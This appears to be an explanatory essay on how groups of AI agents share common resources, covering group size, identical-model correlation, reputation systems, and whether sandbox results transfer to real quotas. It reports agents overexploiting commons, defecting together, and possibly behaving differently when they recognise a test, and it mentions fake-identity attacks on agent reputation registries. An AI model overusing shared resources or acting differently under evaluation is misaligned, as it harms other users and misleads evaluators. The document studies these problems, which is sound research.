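In the larger group of 500, an agent bears almost none of the damage it does. If it leaves a ton of fish uncaught, it also has to trust 499 others not to take that ton for nine months. Reciprocity weakens because retaliation harms everyone equally, so the overfisher bears very little of it.

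Overfishing is also harder to detect in larger groups. The last row assumes that each agent's catch varies independently by about 2 tons a month. An agent that doubles its catch adds 10 tons to the total, which stands out among five agents but is hard to distinguish from normal variation among 500. Publishing every catch would solve this, but somebody would have to read 500 entries a month.

Counting only agents can overstate the problem. If 500 agents are split equally among five firms, and each firm sets one policy for its 100 agents, then each firm bears a fifth of the damage it causes, as an agent in GovSim does. Operators therefore need to count principals as well as agents.

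In tests without communication, Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents from 5 to 100 while keeping the resource at 100 units. With all six standard prompts, groups had almost collapsed by 50 agents. The prompt that asked agents how to divide the resource worked as well with 20 agents as with 5 in the fishery and on the pasture. With 50 agents, the resource still lasted more than half the year under this prompt.

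Some failures were arithmetic errors. With 100 agents on the pasture and four of the standard prompts, more than a fifth of the agents asked for at least half the pool in the first month. Some had worked out how much one user could safely take but forgotten the other 99. Larger groups also have more chances for a fatal mistake. If each agent has a 1% chance of emptying the lake in a given month, the monthly risk is 5% with five agents and 63% with 100.

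Because the pool stayed the same size as the group grew, each agent's safe share fell from 10 units to half a unit. Agents could only take whole units, so 100 of them could preserve the pool only if half took one and half took none. The test can't separate the effect of a larger group from that of a smaller share.

Newer models may cope better with large groups. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game in one shared codebase. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fraction of proposed changes that the groups merged fell steeply as the groups got larger. Later models merged most of their changes, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by avoiding each other's files.

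### Strategies written in advance

The largest test of group size is *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. They requested a collective attitude in half the prompts, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and a selfish one in the other half. The models wrote 9,216 programs, which then played without further model calls.

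The programs played three games of 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share.
- **Collective risk:** each player keeps or contributes one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half contribute.
- **Common-pool resource:** each player takes a small or a double share of a stock that regrows.

The stock in the third game grows with the number of players, so a player's safe share stays the same. Taking a double share from a full stock gains a player two units in a group of any size. If everyone else holds back, the player's next small share shrinks by 0.31 units in a group of four and by 0.016 in a group of 64. The public goods game also gives players less reason to cooperate in larger groups, since a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and 0.03 units in a group of 64.

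Willis and colleagues first fixed the mix of collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the resource game, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's collective programs did well at every size. Gemini's did well in groups of 4 but reached only 50% of the possible range of welfare in groups of 64. Among groups with a selfish majority, larger ones generally did worse.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and attitude. After each set of games, a user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user if they had earned more. This continued for 2,000 generations, with groups of either 4 or 64. In the table, 0% welfare is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest.

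| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Cooperation survives more easily in small groups partly because chance sometimes puts collective users together. If half the users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four has only collective users, and others imitate them because they earn a lot. Random groups of 64 almost never have only collective users, so collective users nearly always play alongside selfish ones, who earn more.

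Welfare in large groups stayed low, between 1% and 26%, when the researchers varied how responsive users were to payoffs. But the labels are a poor guide to behaviour. In groups of four, 44% of users in the resource game ended up selfish, yet welfare was 91%, mainly because most of the selfish users used Gemini, whose selfish programs showed restraint in small groups. All three models also treated the instruction to be "collective" in that game more like a selfish instruction than like "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

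### Do real users match these assumptions?

The programs couldn't communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. How well this fits depends on the resource:

| Resource | Are users anonymous to one another? | Can they communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| API quotas | No on a team's account, yes in Atlassian's app pools | Within a team |
| Computing capacity | Often not on a research cluster, yes at a model provider | On a cluster |
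| Web bandwidth | Yes | No usual channel |
| Auctions | Mostly in advertising, less so in tenders | Suppliers can, but may not legally agree on prices |
| Market liquidity | Usually, in the order book | Outside the exchange, with similar legal limits |
| Human attention | Usually, though readers see account names | Through a project's public tracker, if it has one |

The assumptions fit open websites, shared app pools and model providers best. But model providers can cap each customer's use, and Willis and colleagues' games have no operator. Their motivating example is a rate-limited API, whose allowance comes back after overuse, whereas the stock in their resource game can disappear for good. The result therefore carries over most directly to strangers using an open website whose host can't tell them apart. Even there, users have to imitate one another as the games assume, and they will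 copy less if they can't see what others gain or find it hard to switch.

### A crossover at half the population

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that varied capacity instead of group size. Seven agents competed repeatedly for a resource with one to six places. They used six old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model predicted how many agents would ask for a place next, based on a list of recent counts. A separate program turned that prediction into a weighted coin toss that decided whether the agent would ask.

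Johnson compared groups of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, each agent asked for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The most sophisticated groups contained different models that adjusted how far they trusted their predictions, and in one version the agents also formed factions. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest group overloaded the resource least. When there were places for more than about 60%, the sophisticated groups almost never overloaded it. The crossover stayed near half in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

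The simple agents had an unfair advantage because their odds depended on the capacity and group size, which the experiment hid from the other agents. The crossover also partly results from arithmetic. In the groups with factions, three or four of the seven agents typically asked for a place, which is too many when there are two places but leaves one or two unused when there are five.

The payoff rule further limits what carries over to a real server, because agents could win by staying away, whereas an agent that stays away from a real server gets no work done. If the requests fitted, agents that had asked gained a point and the others lost one. If there were too many requests, agents that had stayed away gained the point. When there was only one place, agents that followed their model's forecast won 84% of rounds even though overload occurred in 91.5% of them, so most of their wins must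 have come from staying away.

Models this small also can't reason about a quota the way current agents can. Johnson argues that they are realistic for small devices without a reliable internet connection. For agents that call APIs or write bug reports, the experiment supports only the general point that the safest behaviour depends on how scarce the resource is.

### A thousand copies of one model

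Agents that run on the same model often make the same choices, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent users. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive and could have discussed their choices first, but over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same moment.

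When agents make similar choices, they can overload a resource without raising average demand. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of sending a request in any minute. If they decide independently, about 100 requests usually arrive each minute, give or take ten. If they all make the same decision, 1,000 requests arrive in about one minute out of ten and none arrive in the rest. A limit of 150 requests a minute would almost never affect the independent agents, but it would refuse 850 requests each time the matching agents all sent one. Correlated selling uses up the buy orders in an order book in the same way.

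Yuan and colleagues proved a limit on how well copies can spread out. If N agents choose independently among K options and nothing tells them apart, then

highest chance that all choose differently = (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

When identical agents choose independently among eight options and have nothing to tell them apart, the chance that they all choose different options is at most 87.5% for two agents and 21% for five, whatever the model or prompt. Names can remove this limit if the agents use them to decide who takes what.

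Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different models. But adding more agents won't necessarily make their behaviour more varied. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a simple coordination game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They found that the effect of group size depended on the model and was not linear, and that the outcome became predictable above a critical size.

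Mixing models helps most when agents need to do different things. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two agents had to divide or share targets without communicating, and each predicted what the other would do. They succeeded in 71% of episodes when both ran on Qwen3.5-35B, 78% when both ran on Gemma-4-26B, and 84% when one ran on each. Pairing Qwen3.5-35B with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, lowered its success rate from 71% to 66%. In Johnson's experiment, variety among the agents reduced overload when places were plentiful and increased it when they were scarce.

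Mixing models is less reliable for restraining how much agents take. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users could choose among all three models, and GPT's selfish programs came to make up most of the population in two of the three games with groups of 64. A mixture of models can therefore smooth out demand for a server while still rewarding whichever model takes the most.

### Anonymity, identity and reputation

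Anonymity means others can't tell which agent took an action. A persistent identity is a name or key that stays the same, which lets others connect an agent's actions over time even if they don't know who runs it. Reputation is what others believe about the holder of an identity because of its past behaviour. A new account has an identity but no reputation. *Synergy* (2026), which describes an agent designed for open networks, notes that without identity, agents start every interaction with no shared history to rely on.

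Even a name without a history can change behaviour. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told pairs of models in a public goods game that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. When both models were instructed to favour the common good, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less, out of 10, if told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to be selfish, the paper's table shows them contributing 2.0 to 3.3 points more, although its text describes a decrease. Most of these differences shrank or vanished after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules each round. The experiment shows that labels can affect contributions, but it doesn't reliably show in which direction.

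### When a reputation changes behaviour

Reputation raised cooperation only modestly in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. Agents changed partners every round and could see what their new partner had done in up to three earlier rounds. Average payoffs reached 32% of the way from full defection to full cooperation, compared with 7% without any arrangement and 59% when the same partners met repeatedly. Also showing agents whom their partner had played against lowered the result from 32% to 23%. The models punished defectors but did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

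Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a reputation system in three games, one of them about sharing resources. Agents rated one another, passed on gossip and decided whom to deal with again. The system kept cooperation from breaking down, as cooperative agents formed clusters and stopped dealing with exploitative ones. Removing any part of the system lowered cooperation.

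The difference may come from the freedom to refuse a partner, which Tewolde and colleagues' agents lacked. Users of a common-pool resource lack it too, since they can't stop sharing a lake with an agent they distrust. A bad reputation has consequences in a commons only if somebody can act on it, such as a host that slows the agent's requests or a maintainer who reads its reports last.

It also has to be expensive to replace. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat once and then return under a new or damaged identity. In simplified form, cheating pays when

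gain from cheating > future business lost + cost of starting again

Suppose an agent with a good reputation earns an extra $100 a week. A new name costs $20 to create and takes ten weeks to catch up at a steady pace. Cheating and starting over under a new name then costs the agent about $520, or $120 if the new name catches up in two weeks. A good reputation also attracts larger jobs, so the agent has more to lose but can also steal more. Gatta and colleagues show that a deposit can discourage cheating but also makes honest work more expensive.

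### Identifying agents in 2026

Existing systems for identifying agents don't yet show reliably how many independent users are behind those agents. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents public registries for identity and reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record was enough to fabricate an agent's reputation, for between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. It also found widespread manipulation through many false identities, known as a Sybil attack, on all three blockchains it studied.

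A valid credential doesn't show how many agents are using it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of running copies can present the same credential, and that the credential can't prove an agent is doing what its principal intended. The signatures that some bots attach to web requests identify an operator, not a number of agents. Checks that a user is a unique human don't help either, because an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct.

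Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified principal. If an agent registers 50 identities that all praise one another, a reputation system could then trace them to one principal and ignore their reviews. Similarly, if use of a shared resource were limited per principal, registering more identities would not give an agent a larger share.

NIST, the US standards agency, is planning how to test ways of identifying agents. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks how companies might identify agents and what information an identity should include. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST has used them to plan a demonstration project. The project will focus on agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and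 the systems they use, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. That could help a firm find out which of its agents is draining a shared account, but it would not help a website identify agents sent by strangers.

### Whose reputation is at stake?

An agent may have little to lose, because its task can end within minutes and the next may start with a new copy that remembers nothing. Anthropic describes agents as entering markets with "no reputation to lose". A bad record can still help others avoid an agent that keeps its name, but it will change the agent's behaviour only if its instructions or training make it act to protect its future access.

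A principal usually has more reason than its agents to care about reputation. It pays the bill, chooses how many agents to run and may need the same service next year. If a host can trace excessive downloads to a firm, the firm can install a cache or run fewer agents. The principal's reputation is therefore the most useful one to track for decisions about volume, provided that the firm can't register under another name.

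The model's developer can change the behaviour of all its customers' agents at once, for example by training them to obey usage limits or wait after a refusal. It is the right party to hold responsible when the same fault appears across many principals, but it can't know every customer's purpose. Judging each agent by its developer would also punish careful users for what careless ones do. If one firm's crawler leads websites to block every agent that runs on the same model, thousands of other firms lose access. The developer's reputation then becomes a shared resource too, and a customer that damages it bears only a small part of the harm.

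## Whether commons experiments have predicted behaviour outside the laboratory

The GovSim studies compare groups of agents inside a sandbox, so they can't show whether an agent that takes little from a simulated lake would also take little from a real quota. Economists have studied the equivalent question in people by comparing how fishermen play a cooperation game with how they fish.

### Fishermen at a table and at a pond

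Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2011), in *From the lab to the field*, ran an experiment with customers of a commercial trout pond in the Netherlands. Up to sixteen people at a time fished for six periods of 40 minutes, in anonymous groups of four that weren't allowed to talk. Each person could catch and keep up to two trout per period. For every fish a person fell short of that limit, the other three group members received €2 each. A group that caught nothing all morning would have earned €72 per person. The researchers put the value of the fish and the fishing at €60.50 at most, so everyone would have been better off if the whole group had caught nothing.

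Other groups fished under the same rules but without the payments. The payments did not make the fishermen fish less. Those who could earn money for their group cast their rods 0.63 times a minute, compared with 0.59 for those who couldn't, and they caught at least as many fish.

The researchers then ran a similar dilemma on paper with virtual fish. Each fish was worth €1 to the person who took it, and each fish left gave 50 cents to each of the other three. Members of a group that took every virtual fish would earn €12 each, and members of a group that took none would earn €18. The average earnings therefore reveal how much people held back:

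| Participants | Setting | Average earnings | Virtual fish left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Students | University laboratory | €12.98 | 16% |
| Fishermen | The pond's restaurant, set up as a laboratory | €13.65 | 28% |
| Fishermen | At the pond, while fishing | €14.30 | 38% |

The fishermen cooperated more than students did, and more at the waterside than at a desk. From these results alone, one would have expected them to show restraint with real trout too.

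Another version at the pond resembled GovSim. Each group started with a quota of eight fish, and whatever part of the quota it left unused could grow before the next hour. Leaving four fish added four more, the largest possible increase. Participants also earned €5 for each fish they caught. A group that took all eight fish in the first hour had to go home, but it could catch 20 in four hours by taking four in each of the first three hours and eight in the last.

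The fishermen cast as often when little of the quota was left as when there was plenty. They also fished no harder in the last hour, when they no longer had a reason to hold back. Yet six of the eight groups had some quota left at the end, because the trout were hard to catch. Under GovSim's survival score, those six groups would have counted as successes.

*Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment* (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop, 2011) reports a related experiment in which fishermen could punish and reward one another. Allowing this often raises cooperation in the laboratory, but it did not raise cooperation among the fishermen.

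Stoop and colleagues conclude that people who will give up money for their group may still refuse to give up fishing. They don't claim that commercial fishermen would behave like hobbyists. Each version of the experiment also had only four to eleven groups, so a small amount of restraint could have gone unnoticed. Still, AI agents face a similar difference between simulated and real resources. An agent in GovSim holds back by writing a smaller number, but an agent on a real quota may have to leave its principal's work unfinished.

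### Predicting who holds back

Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, had a more encouraging result with Brazilian fishermen, most of whom make their living from open-access fishing grounds. Those who were more cooperative in a public goods game and more patient in a test with money exploited the fishing grounds less in their daily work. An earlier version of the study, *Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2008), adds that patience did not predict contributions in the game, which is unsurprising because those contributions had no effect on later rounds.

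The Dutch and Brazilian results can both be right, because a game's results can transfer to real fishing in direction but not in size. Suppose one fisherman leaves 60% of the virtual fish and another leaves 30%, and at sea the first takes nine crates a day and the second takes ten. The game correctly predicts which of them takes more, but it greatly overstates how much either will hold back.

The evidence from social-preference games more broadly is mixed. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) reviewed 26 earlier studies that compared behaviour in games with behaviour outside them. Seven found significant correlations, including Fehr and Leibbrandt's and a 2010 study of Ethiopian forest groups by Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld. Five found none, and 14 had mixed results. Positive findings are more likely to be published, so the overall evidence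 may be weaker than these counts suggest.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez then ran a broader test with 363 people in London. The participants played seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On another day, as they left the laboratory, someone asked each of them to help carry boxes, lend a phone or make a donation. Only one of 48 correlations between behaviour in the games and in these situations was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. But each situation had only 44 to 73 participants. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a weak link.

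Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) later combined the results of many such studies in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. The average correlation between behaviour in the game and behaviour in the field was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. On average, then, the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour in the field. Many of these studies concern generosity or trust, so the average is only a rough guide to how well games predict the way people treat a shared resource.

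### Why the results diverge

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez summarise six reasons, listed by the economists Steven Levitt and John List, why people may behave differently in a laboratory. Experimenters are watching, and participants' choices are unlikely to stay anonymous. The context, the stakes and the kind of people taking part differ from those outside the laboratory. The experiment also limits what people can do and for how long.

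Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether copying the context improves the prediction. Students decided how much of about €5 to give away in the laboratory. A few days later, just after the researchers had paid them €15, they met a charity collector on campus. The researchers made the laboratory game more like that meeting in steps:

| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---:|
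| Give to another student | 0.21 |
| Give to a charity | 0.18 |
| Earn the money first, then give to a charity | 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then give to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Naming a charity made the game more realistic but no better at predicting donations, whereas having students earn the money made a large difference. The versions closer to real giving predicted donations but not interest in volunteering. A sandbox needs to copy the features that affect behaviour on its target resource, and a designer can't assume that making it more realistic will achieve this. The researchers added the features in one fixed order, so each feature's effect might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

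### A dilemma that was only in the text

The text that describes a sandbox to a language model can differ from what the program does. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) had this problem in an experiment with 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew supplies from a common store for eight periods. The text described a dilemma like GovSim's, but the program granted every request in full, even when the store held too little, and partly refilled the store whenever it ran out, so no agent could harm another by taking more.

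A third of the agents did face a real danger. Each started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units a period in costs, and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. To last eight periods, an agent had to take an average of

(8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units a period

Among the agents at risk of running out, 22% of those on Claude did so, as did 25% of those on Llama and 32% of those on Nova, although they could have taken more without harming anyone. The Claude agents that ran out had taken an average of 13.4 units a period. The researchers later asked agents how much they would take at different levels of use by the others, and none chose the maximum at every level.

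Downes and colleagues think the agents may have been acting out the dilemma in the text, but they call the evidence suggestive. The agents couldn't see the code, so holding back was reasonable if they believed the description. That belief doesn't explain as easily why some agents failed to cover their own costs, but the Claude agents that ran out missed the target by an average of only 0.35 units a period, which could be due to poor arithmetic.

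All 135 groups in the experiment kept their store going, but this result is uninformative because the store couldn't fail. Researchers can catch this fault before testing any models by running a scripted agent that takes as much as possible and checking whether the others get less. For a stronger test, Downes and colleagues would limit requests to what the store holds and remove the automatic refill. They would also add a group that receives the same arithmetic and feedback but can't drop out.

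GovSim doesn't have this fault, because overfishing does empty its lake. But real resources often have the opposite problem, a dilemma that nobody describes to the agent. A coding agent testing software may have no instructions about the registry it downloads packages from. If agents respond mainly to the description, those that are careful in a sandbox that explains the commons could still waste a real resource that their instructions don't mention.

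### Human-like groups without human-like individuals

Researchers also use agents as substitutes for people, but a group's average behaviour can then be misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with about 600 agents at a time. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a lone defector earned 10 while its partner got nothing, and two defectors got nothing.

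Of nine models, the researchers chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average came closest to people's. Its groups reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
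| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents varied less than people in all four settings, and much less in three. If the figures for the fixed grid followed a bell curve, about 6% of people would cooperate in fewer than one round in ten, compared with 0.3% of agents. A simulated commons could therefore have a realistic average and still leave out the few users who do most of the damage. Giving the agents different personas did not change the results. Replacing a fifth of them with players that chose at random made some patterns more like those of people but did not correct how agents responded to their neighbours.

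This matters most where people decide how much of a shared resource to use, such as when someone pastes a model's bug report into an email. A sandbox meant to predict AI agents' behaviour needs the same variety as the deployed agents, which may run on different models and follow different instructions, but it doesn't need to resemble people.

### Agents that recognise the game

Hardin's pasture and the prisoner's dilemma are standard textbook examples, so a model's training data probably includes many accounts of how they end. An agent in a simulated fishery may limit its catch because it recognises the story and its moral. It might not show the same restraint with a request quota, where the text doesn't resemble a story about overgrazing.

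An agent may also recognise that it is in a test, whatever story it is given. It might then behave more carefully than it would at work, much as people do when an experimenter is watching, or it might decide that nothing real is at stake and try to win. Sandbox results could therefore understate or overstate the danger. The experiment by Downes and colleagues can't separate the effect of recognising a test from that of ordinary trust in the instructions.

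Researchers can check for the effect by changing an experiment's story while keeping its arithmetic the same. The large gap between results in GovSim's fishery and polluted river scenarios shows that the story matters, although the river may simply be harder to understand. Researchers can also give agents ordinary work that uses a shared resource, without presenting it as a game about sharing.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

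Engineers often allow for uncertainty by making a structure several times stronger than their calculations require. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute, propose something similar for simulations of AI agents:

estimated failure rate in deployment = p × n

The operator multiplies the failure rate in the simulation by a safety factor, which is small for a simple, well-tested simulation and larger for a model of a complex real setting. If agents exhaust a simulated quota in 2% of runs and the factor is 5, the operator should plan for a failure rate of 10%.

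The rule is easy to apply and discourages operators from taking a good result at face value, but it gives no way to calculate n. It also fails when the simulated rate is high or zero. With a factor of 5, a simulated rate of 40% becomes 200%, which is impossible. A rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, even though 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Reid and colleagues warn against treating the absence of failures as proof of safety, and recommend deliberately provoking rare failures.

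A factor above 1 also assumes that the simulation understates how often failure occurs. This held at the trout pond, where people overused the real resource more than the virtual one. The assumption would be wrong for a sandbox that uses a regrowing stock to represent an hourly quota, because the quota recovers after every overuse. If agents in such a sandbox fail in 8% of runs but the real failure rate is 2%, an operator using a factor of 5 prepares for 40% and may impose strict limits that leave capacity idle.

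A safety factor can't correct a sandbox result that gets the direction of an effect wrong. If the sandbox failure rate is 10% with a new rule and 20% without it, multiplying both by 3 gives 30% and 60%, so the rule still looks helpful even if it does harm on the real resource.

### Reweighting the sandbox results

A better correction is possible when researchers know how the sandbox and the target differ. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one setting can be carried to another. The simplest version of their transport formula is

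P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z

- x is the action under study, such as showing agents how much of their quota is left. The term "do(x)" means that researchers impose it instead of merely observing cases where it happens.
- y is the outcome, here that the agents overuse the quota in a given hour.
- z is a feature that differs between the settings, here a short or long feedback delay.
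- P is a probability measured in the sandbox, and P\* is one for the target resource.

The formula takes the overuse rate for each length of delay from the sandbox and weights it by how common that delay is on the target. In this invented example, half the sandbox runs have a long delay, but 80% of real hours do:

| Delay | Overuse, quota hidden | Overuse, quota shown | Share of sandbox runs | Share of real hours |
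|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 30% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Long | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |

In the sandbox as a whole, showing the quota lowers overuse from 40% to 25%. For the real mix of delays, the predicted rates are

- quota hidden: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%
- quota shown: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%

The expected benefit falls from 15 percentage points to 12. Unlike a safety factor above 1, reweighting can also lower an estimate. If 90% of real hours had a short delay, the predicted overuse when the quota is shown would be 13%, about half the sandbox average.

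The calculation assumes that, for a given delay, agents respond to the displayed quota on the real resource as they did in the sandbox. This assumption fails if another difference between the two also affects how agents respond, for example if only the real service counts refused requests as use. The simple formula also assumes that displaying the quota doesn't change the delay. If agents check the display so often that they slow the reports down, the researchers need a more complicated formula.

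Now suppose the researchers never tested a long delay. They know that overuse with the quota shown is 10% when the delay is short, but have no figure for 80% of real hours. Overuse in those hours could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2%

to

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 100% = 82%

More runs with a short delay would not narrow that range. The same problem arises when a sandbox has only regrowth and the target has only resets, since reweighting can't supply a result that nobody measured. Testing every combination of features would take many runs, though. Five features with two settings each make 32 combinations, which would take 960 runs at 30 per combination.

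### A test on a real quota

Researchers could test transfer by running the same agents in a sandbox and under a real quota. Eight agents could share one API account and do real jobs, some of them urgent. The account's owner would cap the group at a fixed number of requests an hour, well below the provider's limit, so the test doesn't affect other customers. The sandbox would copy the cap, the hourly reset, the delay, the treatment of refused requests and the mix of jobs. The model version, instructions and tools would be the same in both settings.

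In half the hours, chosen at random, the agents would see how much of the quota was left and a suggested share for each agent. In the other hours they would see neither. Each hour would start with a full quota and a new set of jobs. The main measure would be the share of requests that the service refuses, but the researchers should also record how many urgent jobs the agents finish, because agents could avoid refusals by doing nothing.

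The trout pond suggests a further comparison, in which each agent has a private quota of one eighth of the total in some hours and so has no reason to hold back for the others. If agents send just as many requests under the shared quota as under private ones, any unused shared allowance is a sign of light demand, not restraint.

The researchers would run the sandbox experiment and publish a prediction before starting on the real account. If showing the figures lowered the refusal rate in the sandbox from 30% to 15%, they could predict a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points on the real quota. If the refusal rate typically varies by 12 points from hour to hour, they could measure the drop to within about 5 points by running 40 hours with the figures and 40 without.

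If refusals fell by 15 points with the real resource, the result would support the claim that the sandbox predicts the size of the effect. A fall of 3 points, with a range from an 8-point drop to a 2-point rise, would refute the predicted size and leave the direction uncertain. If refusals rose by 8 points, the whole range would lie above zero, and the result would refute even the predicted direction.

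To test the mechanism, the researchers could show agents wrong figures in some additional hours. If agents pace themselves by the display, they should send more requests when it overstates the allowance and fewer when it understates it. If the display doesn't change how many requests they send, the sandbox's explanation is wrong for this quota, even if refusals fell as predicted.
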